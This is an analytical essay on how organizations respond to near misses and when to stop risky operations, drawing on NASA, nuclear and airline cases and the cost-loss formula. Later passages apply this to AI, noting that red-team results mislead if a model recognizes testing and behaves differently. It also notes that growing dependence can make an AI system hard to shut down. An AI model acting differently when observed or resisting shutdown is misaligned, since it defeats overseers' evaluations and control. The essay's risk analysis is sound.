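NASA reclassified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also includes Challenger and Columbia. Nobody was hurt on Starliner, and NASA applied the label because of the loss of control and the financial cost. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* reproduces a statement in which NASA acknowledged that Boeing had built the capsule but NASA had accepted it and launched two people in it. NASA failed to stop before launch, although it did stop in time on the return. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, Boeing responded that it had made substantial progress on technical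 fixes and changed its culture.

### What case studies leave out

The NRC makes about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Investigators examined the Davis-Besse decision closely because a hole turned up in the reactor. In the same month, the agency let another of the 12 high-risk plants, D.C. Cook Unit 2, run 19 days past the deadline, partly because the unit had been idle earlier in the year. The Inspector General wrote only a few sentences about that extension.

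Choosing cases by their outcome makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose regulators receive 200 similar warnings, let every operation continue, and see four accidents. Each inquiry will find a warning that officials set aside, and someone who reads only those four reports may conclude that such warnings usually precede disaster, even though 98 percent of them came to nothing. Stopping all 200 operations would have prevented the four accidents but caused 196 unnecessary shutdowns, which might be justified for airliners but perhaps not for something less dangerous.

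Unnecessary shutdowns also leave little for investigators to study. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in December 2018, the Ethiopian crash would not have happened, and airlines could have complained that the agency had overreacted to a single accident, a charge that would have been hard to disprove.

Inspections at the other reactors in the NRC's survey show how hard it is to define a false alarm. By mid-November 2001, six of the high-risk plants had reported their results. Four had found small cracks around nozzles, none of which the NRC judged an immediate danger. These inspections provided much of the evidence that Davis-Besse was cracked too, even though each might look like wasted effort on its own. Some NRC staff, however, found the results reassuring because the cracks were small.

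Hindsight also distorts the cases. Once investigators know about the hole, clogged air filters and white deposits look like obvious signs of corrosion, but people at the plant had seen them among many other minor faults. Meserve complained of "Monday-morning quarterbacking," and he was right that the NRC's staff could not have taken into account a hole they did not know about. It is still fair to criticize them for putting off an inspection when they knew so little about the state of the head, since inspections can also find problems nobody expected.

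Meserve himself relied on hindsight when it favored the agency, arguing that the inspection had validated the staff's judgment because the cracks were within the range they had predicted. GAO also cited the absence of an accident as one reason for not necessarily questioning the decision. But even at the NRC's estimate of a 1 in 50 chance per year of losing a nozzle, the plant had a more than 99 percent chance of getting through seven weeks without losing one.

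Documents written before anyone knew the outcome are less vulnerable to this problem. The NRC's draft order and the FAA's estimate of 15.4 accidents are two examples. Barnett published his criticism after the second MAX crash, and Long wrote his memo after the discovery of the hole, although he had raised his hand in support of the order in November 2001. Even the early documents come from only a handful of decisions. To learn how often organizations set aside similar warnings without harm, researchers need records of uneventful operations, or experiments in which they control the outcome.

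## Experiments and industry data on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat a near miss as a warning. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions were always the same but led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Some participants were students, and others were NASA employees and contractors.

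Suppose a manager skips the test of a valve to save time. In one version of the story, the valve works. In another, it happens to jam open and the mission succeeds. In a third, it jams shut and the spacecraft is lost. The manager makes the same mistake each time, and only luck decides which way the valve jams.

Dillon and Tinsley's participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. Both the students and the NASA staff showed this pattern. The researchers concluded that the manager and the organization both lose a chance to learn, because nobody holds the manager accountable for the near miss.

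### Feeling safer at the same odds

A generous rating endangers no one by itself, so Dillon and Tinsley ran a second set of experiments in which people chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one, everyone received the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. The researchers also built a computer task in which students entered a vehicle's daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage, with payoffs at stake. People who knew about a near miss tended to make the riskier choice.

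They did so without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their perceived risk, meaning how dangerous the situation felt, did fall. A driver who has crossed a frozen lake once may estimate the same chance of falling through on the second trip but feel calmer about it. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that people calculate probability by following rules but sense danger through associations. The driver would then feel calmer because they now associate the lake with a safe arrival.

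This result complicates the distinction between believing that a danger is small and requiring strong evidence of it before stopping. Suppose a team still puts the chance of failure at 5 percent but no longer finds 5 percent alarming. To an outsider, the team seems to require stronger evidence than before, although nobody decided to tolerate more danger. An auditor would struggle to detect the change because the figure in the team's files stays the same.

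Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, reported four further studies and attributed the effect to base-rate neglect, which is paying too little attention to how often something generally fails and too much to the details of the case at hand. Kirshner prompted some people to think abstractly and others to think concretely, expecting concrete thinking to make people focus on details. Those prompted to think concretely rated a manager responsible for a near miss more highly. Another study found signs of base-rate neglect in personal decisions about natural disasters. Kirshner had no part in the original experiments, so the studies are useful independent support, but they tested what strengthens or weakens the effect and did not repeat the experiments exactly.

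### What 24 safe flights prove

Whether people are wrong to feel safer after a safe outcome depends on how much that outcome should reassure them. The space shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger without losing a crew. If the chance of a loss on each flight is p, and the flights are alike and independent, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. Statisticians commonly ask how large p could be before such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

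(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record was therefore consistent with a chance of loss as high as about 12 percent per flight, or roughly one flight in nine. This is an upper limit, not a best guess. Dividing three by the number of safe flights gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

By this rule, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to support its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from the flight record alone. At one launch a day, that would take more than 800 years. The record of 24 safe flights also could do little to settle the disagreement between the managers and the engineers who put the chance of a loss at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79 percent chance that all 24 flights would be safe. Someone who started out thinking both figures equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in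 the managers' figure after those flights.

The limit of 12 percent also applies only to flights like the first 24, and not to a launch at 31°F.

A record that counts only losses also leaves out what engineers find when they inspect the hardware. Suppose that a joint is either sound or faulty, and that its flights end as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Result of a flight | Sound joint | Faulty joint |
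|---|---:|---:|
| Returns undamaged | 97.9% | 55% |
| Returns damaged | 2% | 40% |
| Vehicle lost | 0.1% | 5% |

An engineer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the joint is faulty. Then a flight returns damaged. This result is 20 times as likely with a faulty joint as with a sound one, so the odds of a fault rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69 percent. The chance of losing the next flight rises from about 0.6 percent to 3.5 percent.

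A manager who starts with the same beliefs but records only that the vehicle returned safely will reach the opposite conclusion. A safe return is slightly more likely with a sound joint (99.9 percent) than with a faulty one (95 percent), so the manager's probability of a fault falls from 10 percent to 9.6 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the condition of the joint, which is the most important fact about the flight.

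There is a reasonable objection to treating every near miss as bad news. For damage to destroy a vehicle, the damage has to occur and it also has to be fatal. A damaged vehicle that lands safely is evidence that damage is more common than people thought, but also that a vehicle can survive it. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the estimate for Davis-Besse's nozzles, can put rough numbers on both. After ten undamaged flights, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance of damage on the next flight. With no experience of damage at all, it gives a 1 in 2 chance that damage would be fatal:

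1/12 × 1/2 = 1/24, or 4.2 percent

If the eleventh flight returns damaged, the chance of damage rises to 2 in 13, and the chance that damage is fatal falls to 1 in 3:

2/13 × 1/3 = 2/39, or 5.1 percent

The danger has risen slightly. If the next nine flights also return damaged, the estimate falls back to exactly 1 in 24. A long run of survived damage can therefore be good evidence of safety, which is probably the best defense of NASA engineers' reasoning about the O-rings. This defense works only if the damage is about equally severe each time and the conditions stay the same, and neither was true of the O-rings.

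Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants might have been revising their estimates of how likely failure was. Their results suggest a different explanation, since people felt safer and took more risk without necessarily thinking failure had become less likely.

### When a near miss frightens people

Some near misses do make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. If a storm brings down a large tree just beside a house, the owner can conclude that the house came through well or that the tree almost went through the roof.

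The researchers compared these interpretations in experiments about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the later danger and took more risks, such as not protecting themselves. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern appeared in groups with different amounts of real experience of the hazards, so the earlier results were probably not limited to stories about space missions.

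The wording of official reports can affect how people interpret a near miss. When NASA called a foam strike "in-family," the label drew attention to the shuttles that had survived earlier strikes. A report of the same strike could have begun with where the damage was and how close it came to a critical part.

Evidence from real evacuations is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened the southeastern United States in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no evidence that this had produced a "cry wolf" effect by the time Hurricane Fran arrived. Their finding does not directly contradict the experiments, because residents may have seen Bertha as a disaster that almost happened, and they could also watch the forecasts and their neighbors. But it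 is a reason not to assume that one narrow escape will make people complacent outside the laboratory.

### Reminders and reports at NASA

Organizations might be able to influence how people interpret near misses. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, tested this in three studies with MBA students and with NASA managers and contractors. Both the students and the NASA participants examined near misses more critically after subtle prompts that emphasized accountability, the project's importance or avoiding risk.

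The result is encouraging because prompts require almost no resources. However, people in an experiment have few other demands on their attention, whereas at NASA a prompt would have competed with messages such as the Node 2 countdown.

*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, published in the Journal of Management, looked for a similar effect in reports of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions. The reports covered 1989 to 2010, according to Design World. NASA staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the organization emphasized safety and when a project had high stakes, and the two factors interacted. Laboratory experiments confirmed that each factor could help people distinguish a near miss from a success.

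The NASA data count reports, not failures. A higher rate may mean that staff were better at recognizing trouble, but engineers may also find more faults in an important spacecraft because they inspect it more thoroughly. In the laboratory experiments, everyone could judge the same event, which makes it more plausible that recognition explains at least part of the increase.

By contrast, a 2013 conference paper by Dillon, Edward Rogers, Peter Madsen and Tinsley found a downward trend in the anomalies NASA recorded on successive space shuttle missions before the loss of Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia, according to Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. The 2013 paper suggested that NASA had come to regard many anomalies as normal and had stopped reporting them.

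A falling count could also mean that engineers were fixing faults as the program matured. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a measure of faults that does not depend on people reporting them. Photographs and inspections provide one for the foam. They show that the tank continued to shed it, so at least for this fault, the count fell because NASA classified it differently and not because engineers had fixed it.

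### What launch companies learn from failure

Rocket launches are useful for studying how organizations learn because there have been thousands and anyone can see whether a rocket reached orbit. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used launches from around the world between 1957 and 2004 to separate the effects of past failures and past successes on whether an organization's later launches succeeded. The chance of success increased with the number of launches that had already failed. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that organizations lost knowledge gained from success more quickly than knowledge gained from failure.

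Madsen and Desai compared failures with successes, so their main result does not test how organizations respond to near misses. It does appear to fit the experiments well. Organizations are forced to investigate failures but have little reason to investigate successes, and they would learn as little from a near miss that passes for a success as from a real success.

The standard method for such studies has also drawn serious criticism. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied it to simulated data in which no organization learned anything, and the method still produced strong and statistically significant evidence of learning. Using improved methods, the paper found no direct evidence of learning from failure in data on liver transplants.

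A simple example shows one way such a false result can arise. Suppose many companies each launch two rockets, and every launch is like a coin toss, with a 50 percent chance of success whatever happened before. A researcher compares each company only with itself, to allow for differences in ability between companies. Companies with two successes or two failures show no change, so they drop out of the comparison. Every remaining company had either a failure followed by a success or a success followed by a failure. The researcher will therefore find that failure always led to improvement and success always led to decline, even though the first launch had no effect on the second. The distortion shrinks with longer records but may not disappear.

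This criticism means that a statistical link between past failures and later success is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The same applies to any study that predicts an organization's results from a running count of its own earlier results. Launch companies may still have learned from their failures. Hospitals that transplant livers differ from rocket makers in many ways, and engineers have often traced a launch failure to a particular part and redesigned it.

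### Near misses at US airlines

Airlines have so few accidents that they need to learn from near misses. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, put the statistical risk on US commercial airlines at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. They asked whether airlines this safe could still improve.

They measured how an airline's safety performance changed after different kinds of event. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They improved after near misses only where there were obvious signs of major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that airlines paid more attention to risks that had already caused accidents than to those that might. He also said that airlines paid more attention to near misses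 than any other industry did, but that apparently benign ones "might be slipping through the cracks."

The airline results agree more with the 2012 experiments than with the 2008 ones. Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's 2008 experiments treated a near miss much like a success, whereas airlines distinguished between near misses and acted on the alarming ones. One likely reason is that airlines employ people to collect and study incidents, while a participant in an experiment has only a short description and no colleague whose job is to question it.

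It is harder to say whether airlines were wrong to neglect the rest. In its account of the study, Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business cites the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident, which includes any occurrence, other than an accident, that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation." Many such events come nowhere near a disaster, and an airline that investigated all of them equally would have less time for the dangerous ones. To show that airlines had overlooked real warnings, researchers would need to find that the neglected kinds of incident later caused accidents more often than the airlines had reason to expect. That is difficult because there are so few accidents.

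Definitions of a near miss also vary between industries. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that aviation can rely on a shared, practical sense of the term, such as two aircraft almost colliding, while the nuclear and chemical industries draw on their engineering culture. One industry may therefore record more near misses than another because it counts different events.

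### Thirty-three studies of high-risk work

Research that uses the term "normalization of deviance" is broader than the work on near misses, but its evidence is weaker. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and selected 33 papers on hazardous industries, 14 of them on healthcare. They left out papers that dealt only with the shuttle disasters, so their review shows how widely researchers have applied the idea outside NASA.

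None of the 33 papers was a controlled experiment. Thirteen are conceptual, developing an argument without new data, and most of the others analyze accidents, malpractice claims or earlier publications. Only five used interviews, focus groups or direct observation, and these were small. Two studies of train and tram driving had 28 and 23 participants, and a study of aviation interviewed 28 people.

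Sedlar and colleagues recorded which themes each paper discussed, not how often normalization occurs. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. The gradual loss of a sense of danger appeared in only three of them, compared with eight of nine papers on the chemical, energy and similar industries. These counts are evidence of what researchers write about, but they can't establish that production pressure causes more harm in hospitals, particularly as only one person coded the papers and the reviewers did not formally assess their quality.

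The papers also use the term more loosely than Vaughan did. Many describe shortcuts that workers take on their own, such as getting the room ready sooner for the next patient by disconnecting a monitor before the current one has fully woken from anesthesia. A hospital may tolerate this for years without officially accepting it. The review is better evidence that people get used to breaking rules than that organizations officially relax them.

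Some of its material still helps explain how a threshold for stopping might change. In the rail study, drivers had changed how they interpreted signals so that they could keep trains moving, and on some journeys they routinely drove under cautionary signals the whole way. When a warning is almost always on, drivers can no longer use it to judge when to slow down. In the aviation interviews, experienced pilots described growing used to bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced pilots.

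Sedlar and colleagues also describe a "cycle of failure" that Heimann proposed in 2005. An organization is at first determined to avoid accidents and accepts the cost of many precautions. When few accidents follow, its managers worry more about waste and delay, and they relax the precautions until there is a major failure. This is a plausible account of how a good safety record could raise the evidence an organization demands before it stops. But Heimann's paper is one of the 13 conceptual ones, so the cycle is a hypothesis that still needs data on how much evidence organizations required at different times.

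The review also cites work by Schweitzer and Mix on French media after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Public support for nuclear power in France changed little, which Schweitzer and Mix attributed largely to the country's heavy reliance on it. If they are right, needing a technology can make its risks seem more normal. French people may instead have drawn on decades of experience with their own reactors and thought that an accident in Japan, after a tsunami, had little bearing on them.

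### From one judgment to years of reviews

The laboratory experiments provide the clearest evidence that a near miss can cause people to take more risk, because the researchers decided who learned about the near miss. They are much weaker evidence about a process that takes years, because participants judge a short case or work through a simulated task, and have no career, budget or reputation that depends on the project. At NASA, engineers often had to assess damage that they had declared acceptable a few months earlier. Reversing that judgment would have meant admitting a mistake to their superiors.

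The experiments also leave out official decisions to accept a problem. People who join an organization later inherit those decisions without having experienced the original alarm. The participants in 2008 felt safer even though no one had changed a rule. Their behavior may explain why a tired or hurried reviewer accepts one damaged part, but not how the accepted damage grows from one review to the next.

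It is also unclear how individual errors add up in a group. A second reviewer might notice what the first one missed, or might rely on the same summary and repeat the mistake. Researchers who test people one at a time cannot find out which happens more often.

The near-miss experiments varied what people knew about past outcomes but not the cost of stopping, so they do not provide an estimate of how much more evidence someone will demand when a shutdown costs a million dollars instead of a thousand. The field studies do not provide one either. Some of the same researchers also worked on both the experiments and the field studies. Dillon, Tinsley and Madsen collaborated on much of the research on NASA and the airlines, so agreement between these studies is less reassuring than agreement between separate research groups would be.

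Sedlar and colleagues recommend experiments with fictional scenarios that resemble real workplaces. These would be easy to run, but most would again measure only a single judgment. In a closer test, small teams would operate a simulated plant over many sessions. New members would replace old ones, and each team would set the damage limits that the next team inherits. The researchers would know the true probability of an accident throughout and could vary the cost of shutting the plant down.

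## When a higher bar for stopping is justified and when it is drift

The near-miss experiments did not vary the cost of stopping, but decision theory has a formula for how much more evidence to require before a costlier shutdown. Meteorologists call it the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to the early twentieth century.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that continuing will cause a loss, L the size of that loss, and C the cost of stopping. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, derive the rule for an organizer who may cancel an event because of the weather. Going ahead costs L with probability p, or p × L on average. Canceling costs C whatever the weather does. The organizer should therefore cancel when

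p × L > C

or, dividing both sides by L, when

p > C / L

The evidence threshold for acting is a probability of C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) applies this rule to a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a hurricane. If evacuating costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, the governor should order it once the probability of that loss exceeds 10 percent.

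The evidence required for a shutdown should depend only on the ratio between the cost of stopping and the harm expected from continuing if the fault is real. Grounding 400 aircraft costs more than grounding 40, but the larger fleet would also have more crashes, so its size alone does not justify requiring stronger evidence.

The formula assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If stopping would prevent only half of it, the threshold doubles. This matters for AI because some arguments about existential risk assume that people could not easily shut down a malfunctioning AI agent. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that these arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If control over a system is likely to weaken with time, the formula favors stopping early, while a shutdown still works.

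It also assumes that p is a sound estimate, that someone can put a number on L, and that C and L fall on the same people. A company might bear the full cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the damage from an accident. If C is 10 and the total damage is 1,000, the company's threshold is 10 percent, while the threshold for society is 1 percent. A higher bar can therefore be in the company's interest without being justified.

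### Rudner and the cost of a mistake

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) reached a similar conclusion about science in general. Nobody can completely verify a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

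The cost-loss formula quantifies Rudner's point. An organization should accept the hypothesis "this is safe to continue" only if its probability is at least 1 − C/L, which is 99 percent when the threshold for stopping is 1 percent. By the same formula, demanding the proof "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that Thiokol's engineers felt they had to supply would have been reasonable only if delaying Challenger cost almost as much as losing it.

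Some philosophers objected that a scientist can report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that the figure is correct, which again requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

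Even if Rudner is right that nobody can completely separate the two judgments, an organization gains a lot by trying. If an engineer reports a 2 percent chance of disaster and a manager replies that the company stops at 10 percent, anyone can later check both figures. But if the engineer reports only that the risk is "acceptable", nobody can tell whether the engineer thought the danger was small or the shutdown was expensive. Rudner himself wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments, because making them unconsciously leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control."

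### Two reasons to keep running

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would cost $1,000 million and a shutdown would cost $10 million, so stopping is worthwhile if the probability of an accident is above 1 percent. The operators start with a 0.1 percent probability that the plant is "dangerous", meaning that continuing will cause the accident. They then see a warning sign that is 20 times as likely in a dangerous plant as in a safe one. The odds of danger rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 percent. Continuing would now cost about $20 million on average, so the operators should stop.

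Two different changes would lead them to continue:

| | Original case | Stopping costs more | Warning marked down |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of stopping (millions) | $10 | $100 | $10 |
| Threshold | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| How much likelier the warning is if the plant is dangerous | 20 times | 20 times | 5 times |
| Estimated danger | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Decision | Stop | Continue | Continue |

When the cost of stopping rises to $100 million, continuing is consistent with the formula. The operators still believe the danger is 2 percent, and they accept an average loss of about $20 million to avoid a certain loss of $100 million.

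When the operators lower the warning to 5, they believe that continuing costs only $5 million on average. If 20 was the right figure, continuing costs about $20 million on average, which is more than the $10 million it saves. This is drift, because the operators have changed what they accept without deciding to tolerate more danger.

Changing the figure would not be drift if they had learned something. The figure of 20 might come from an assumption that the warning appears in 20 percent of dangerous plants and 1 percent of safe ones. If a survey finds the warning in 4 percent of safe plants, the correct figure becomes 5.

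The operators could also leave the warning at 20 and look for evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean set of tests should reassure an AI developer. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives a harmful response to one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000. If 520 test prompts produce no harm, the odds of the worse rate are multiplied by only 0.77. That would reduce a 2 percent probability to 1.5 percent, still above a 1 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 1,400 clean tests in total.

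Clean tests are much stronger evidence when the harm is more common. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 520 clean tests cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14, enough to justify continuing. These figures assume that the tests are independent, and that assumption fails if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Even a justified increase in the threshold for stopping can leave most warnings too weak to trigger a shutdown. If operators start with a 0.1 percent probability that the plant is dangerous, a warning must be about 10 times more likely in a dangerous plant than in a safe one to raise that probability to 1 percent. To raise it to 10 percent, the warning must be 111 times more likely, and few observations of a complicated system provide evidence that strong.

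### Signs that separate them

An outsider sees only that the plant is still running, but the organization's records may help explain why. The clearest evidence of a justified change is an open decision to raise the threshold, made by someone with the authority to do so. The record should give the old threshold, the new one and the cost that explains the difference. A signature alone is not enough, since NASA's reviewers also signed each time they accepted more damage.

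If people discount a warning only after they learn what acting on it would cost, that is a sign of drift. A reviewer who judged on Monday that the warning was 20 times likelier in a dangerous plant than in a safe one should not lower that figure to 5 on Friday because the finance department has estimated the cost of a shutdown. At Davis-Besse, the NRC drafted a shutdown order, then accepted safety measures whose benefit it had not calculated.

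This sign can mislead, because an expensive decision deserves a closer look at the evidence. But a closer look should sometimes make a warning seem more serious. If it only produces reasons for continuing, the cost has probably influenced the estimate of the risk. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down how much a given warning would change their minds before anyone calculates what the shutdown would cost.

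Another partial way to tell learning from normalization is to check whether changes in a standard follow safety findings or follow schedules and competitors' actions. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) propose this test in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and suggest applying it to successive revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks. They expect revisions that reflect learning to qualify or strengthen some limits, and revisions that reflect normalization to use steadily more permissive language.

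The test needs many revisions to work well. Developers often test a model most thoroughly just before releasing it, so safety findings and competitive events tend to coincide. Competition can also raise a company's cost of stopping, because its customers may leave. But much of that cost is not a loss to society, because the rival gains the customers the company loses.

### Why waiting can make stopping harder

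So far C has been fixed, but people usually come to rely on a system more over time. They connect other work to it, and those who knew the old methods leave.

Suppose a company's cost of switching off an AI system, C, doubles every year from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, while L stays at 1,000. The threshold then rises from 1 percent to 2, 4 and 8 percent. If the estimated danger starts at 0.8 percent and also doubles every year, it never reaches the threshold. After three years the company is running a system with a 6.4 percent chance of disaster, although at the start it would have stopped at 1 percent.

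Each of these decisions follows the formula, and nobody has misjudged the evidence. If the company made a mistake, it was becoming more dependent without counting the lost ability to stop as a downside.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts something similar could happen to whole economies. It compares AI to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense losses, and expects dependence to grow through small, sensible decisions that each save time or money. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to turn a system off but lack a workable alternative. Independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work, and rehearsed procedures for switching over would reduce C.

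AI might also make some of these changes easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents could handle a move between software platforms, including converting the data and running both systems until the new one is stable, and so drive the cost of switching toward zero. That would help a company replace a faulty model with a better one, but it would help much less if the company had reason to distrust all the available models, including the agents managing the move.

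Waiting is still often sensible, because better evidence may arrive. Jewson and his colleagues extend the cost-loss model to an organizer who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or wait for Friday's forecast and pay more. In their extended model, stopping now is better when

C_now < a × C_later + (1 − a) × b × L

Here a is the probability that the new evidence will justify a stop, and b is the probability of a loss if it does not. The right-hand side is therefore the average loss from waiting.

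Return to the chemical plant with a 2 percent chance of danger, where stopping now costs $10 million. An investigation would raise an alarm at 80 percent of dangerous plants and 10 percent of safe ones. It has an 11.4 percent chance of raising an alarm here, after which the danger would be 14 percent. Without an alarm the danger would fall to about 0.45 percent. The best choice now depends on what a later shutdown would cost:

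- If it still costs $10 million, waiting costs about $5 million on average, so the operators should wait.
- If it costs $100 million, waiting costs about $15 million, so they should stop now.
- If it costs $200 million, the threshold will be 20 percent, and even an alarm would not justify stopping. The investigation cannot change the decision, and waiting costs the full $20 million.

The operators should wait only if they expect the later shutdown to cost less than about $53 million. The model also assumes that the loss cannot occur during the wait, just as bad weather on Thursday cannot spoil an event on Saturday. A plant or an AI system can do harm during the investigation, which is another reason to stop early.

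*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defends deferring work on some AI risks on the grounds that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise, and that AI progress does not usually come in large jumps. This argument concerns which risks to work on first, not when to shut down a running system, but it depends on a similar condition, that useful evidence will arrive while it is still easy to act.

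People can also use the promise of better evidence as an excuse for delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, where calls for more evidence helped delay regulation and protect industry. They argue that the first goal of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. In the plant example, waiting has value only because someone carries out the investigation.

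### Theories of drift and what would refute them

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, offer one of two older theories of why an organization's judgment of danger might move in one direction. They call the process "fine-tuning." Repeated success and growing familiarity with a situation change what decision-makers believe about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system as they try to learn from experience. These adjustments make success less likely and continue until there is a serious failure.

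*Lessons Learned Murphys Corollary*, a discussion of flight testing, describes how a team concludes after several good outcomes that its criteria for flying were unnecessarily strict and that it could have flown in slightly worse conditions. The risk can then build up quickly. If each flight has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten flights is just under 10 percent. If the team relaxes its criteria after each success so that the chance of failure rises by one percentage point each time, the chance of at least one failure in ten flights is about 43 percent.

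The safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, put more weight on cost and effort. He described work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the company goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. As everyone experiments with small changes, practice tends to move toward the safety boundary.

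Rasmussen also explained that people may not notice this migration because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defense, so weakening one has no immediate effect. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, people in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save time or money, and none could see how their choices combined. Unlike Vaughan's normalization of deviance, the migration needs no official decision, so it describes shortcuts and neglected safeguards better than it describes NASA's formal reviews.

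One objection to both theories is that they can explain any outcome. A defender can treat a disaster as evidence of drift, and can explain the absence of one by saying it has not happened yet, since fine-tuning continues "until a serious failure occurs." Rasmussen allows safety campaigns to push practice back from the boundary, which is realistic but makes his theory harder to refute. A defender can say that cost pressure outweighed the campaign if practice becomes riskier, and that the campaign outweighed cost pressure if practice becomes safer.

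Barkett and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own work on AI developers. The full evidence for normalization exists only after the failure, and until then the same events could also be organizations learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that their three historical cases, all well-documented failures, cannot show how often drift leads to disaster.

Researchers can test these theories by measuring safety margins before they know the outcome. Rasmussen's theory implies that margins such as the frequency of inspections should shrink as financial pressure grows, even where no accident follows. It would count against the theory if many organizations under heavy pressure kept their margins the same. Starbuck and Milliken's claim that only a serious failure stops margins from shrinking looks too strong, because US airlines also improved after alarming near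 misses.

Rasmussen's practical advice holds up fairly well despite this objection. He doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them, and thought safety campaigns worked only while someone kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it. A threshold that an organization writes down in advance is one such boundary.

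### Losses too large for the formula

The formula works best for losses that an organization can survive and average over many decisions. The university class notes *Meteorology 5540* warn that a catastrophe's small probability may fall below the threshold, yet the catastrophe may still ruin the person who accepts the risk.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion repeatedly faces a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything, which it could avoid each time by paying $10 million. By the formula, it should continue, because the average loss is only $5 million. But if it continues 50 times, it has a 22 percent chance of going bankrupt. An insurer covering hundreds of similar companies can rely on the average, but an owner who cannot start again may prefer to pay. The owner can account for this in the formula by counting bankruptcy as a loss of more than $1 billion.

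A threshold for stopping is harder to apply to human extinction or any other irreparable loss. If the loss is a million times the cost of stopping, the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of that loss. It would take about 3 million safe operations to support a probability that low from the record alone. Tests have similar limits. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean tests could not halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate, if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

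Treating the loss as infinite does not solve the problem. Any danger above zero would then justify stopping, however weak the evidence and whatever finite loss stopping caused. If stopping also carried a tiny chance of catastrophe, perhaps because hospitals or power stations depended on the system, both options would have an infinite expected loss and the formula would not show which was better.

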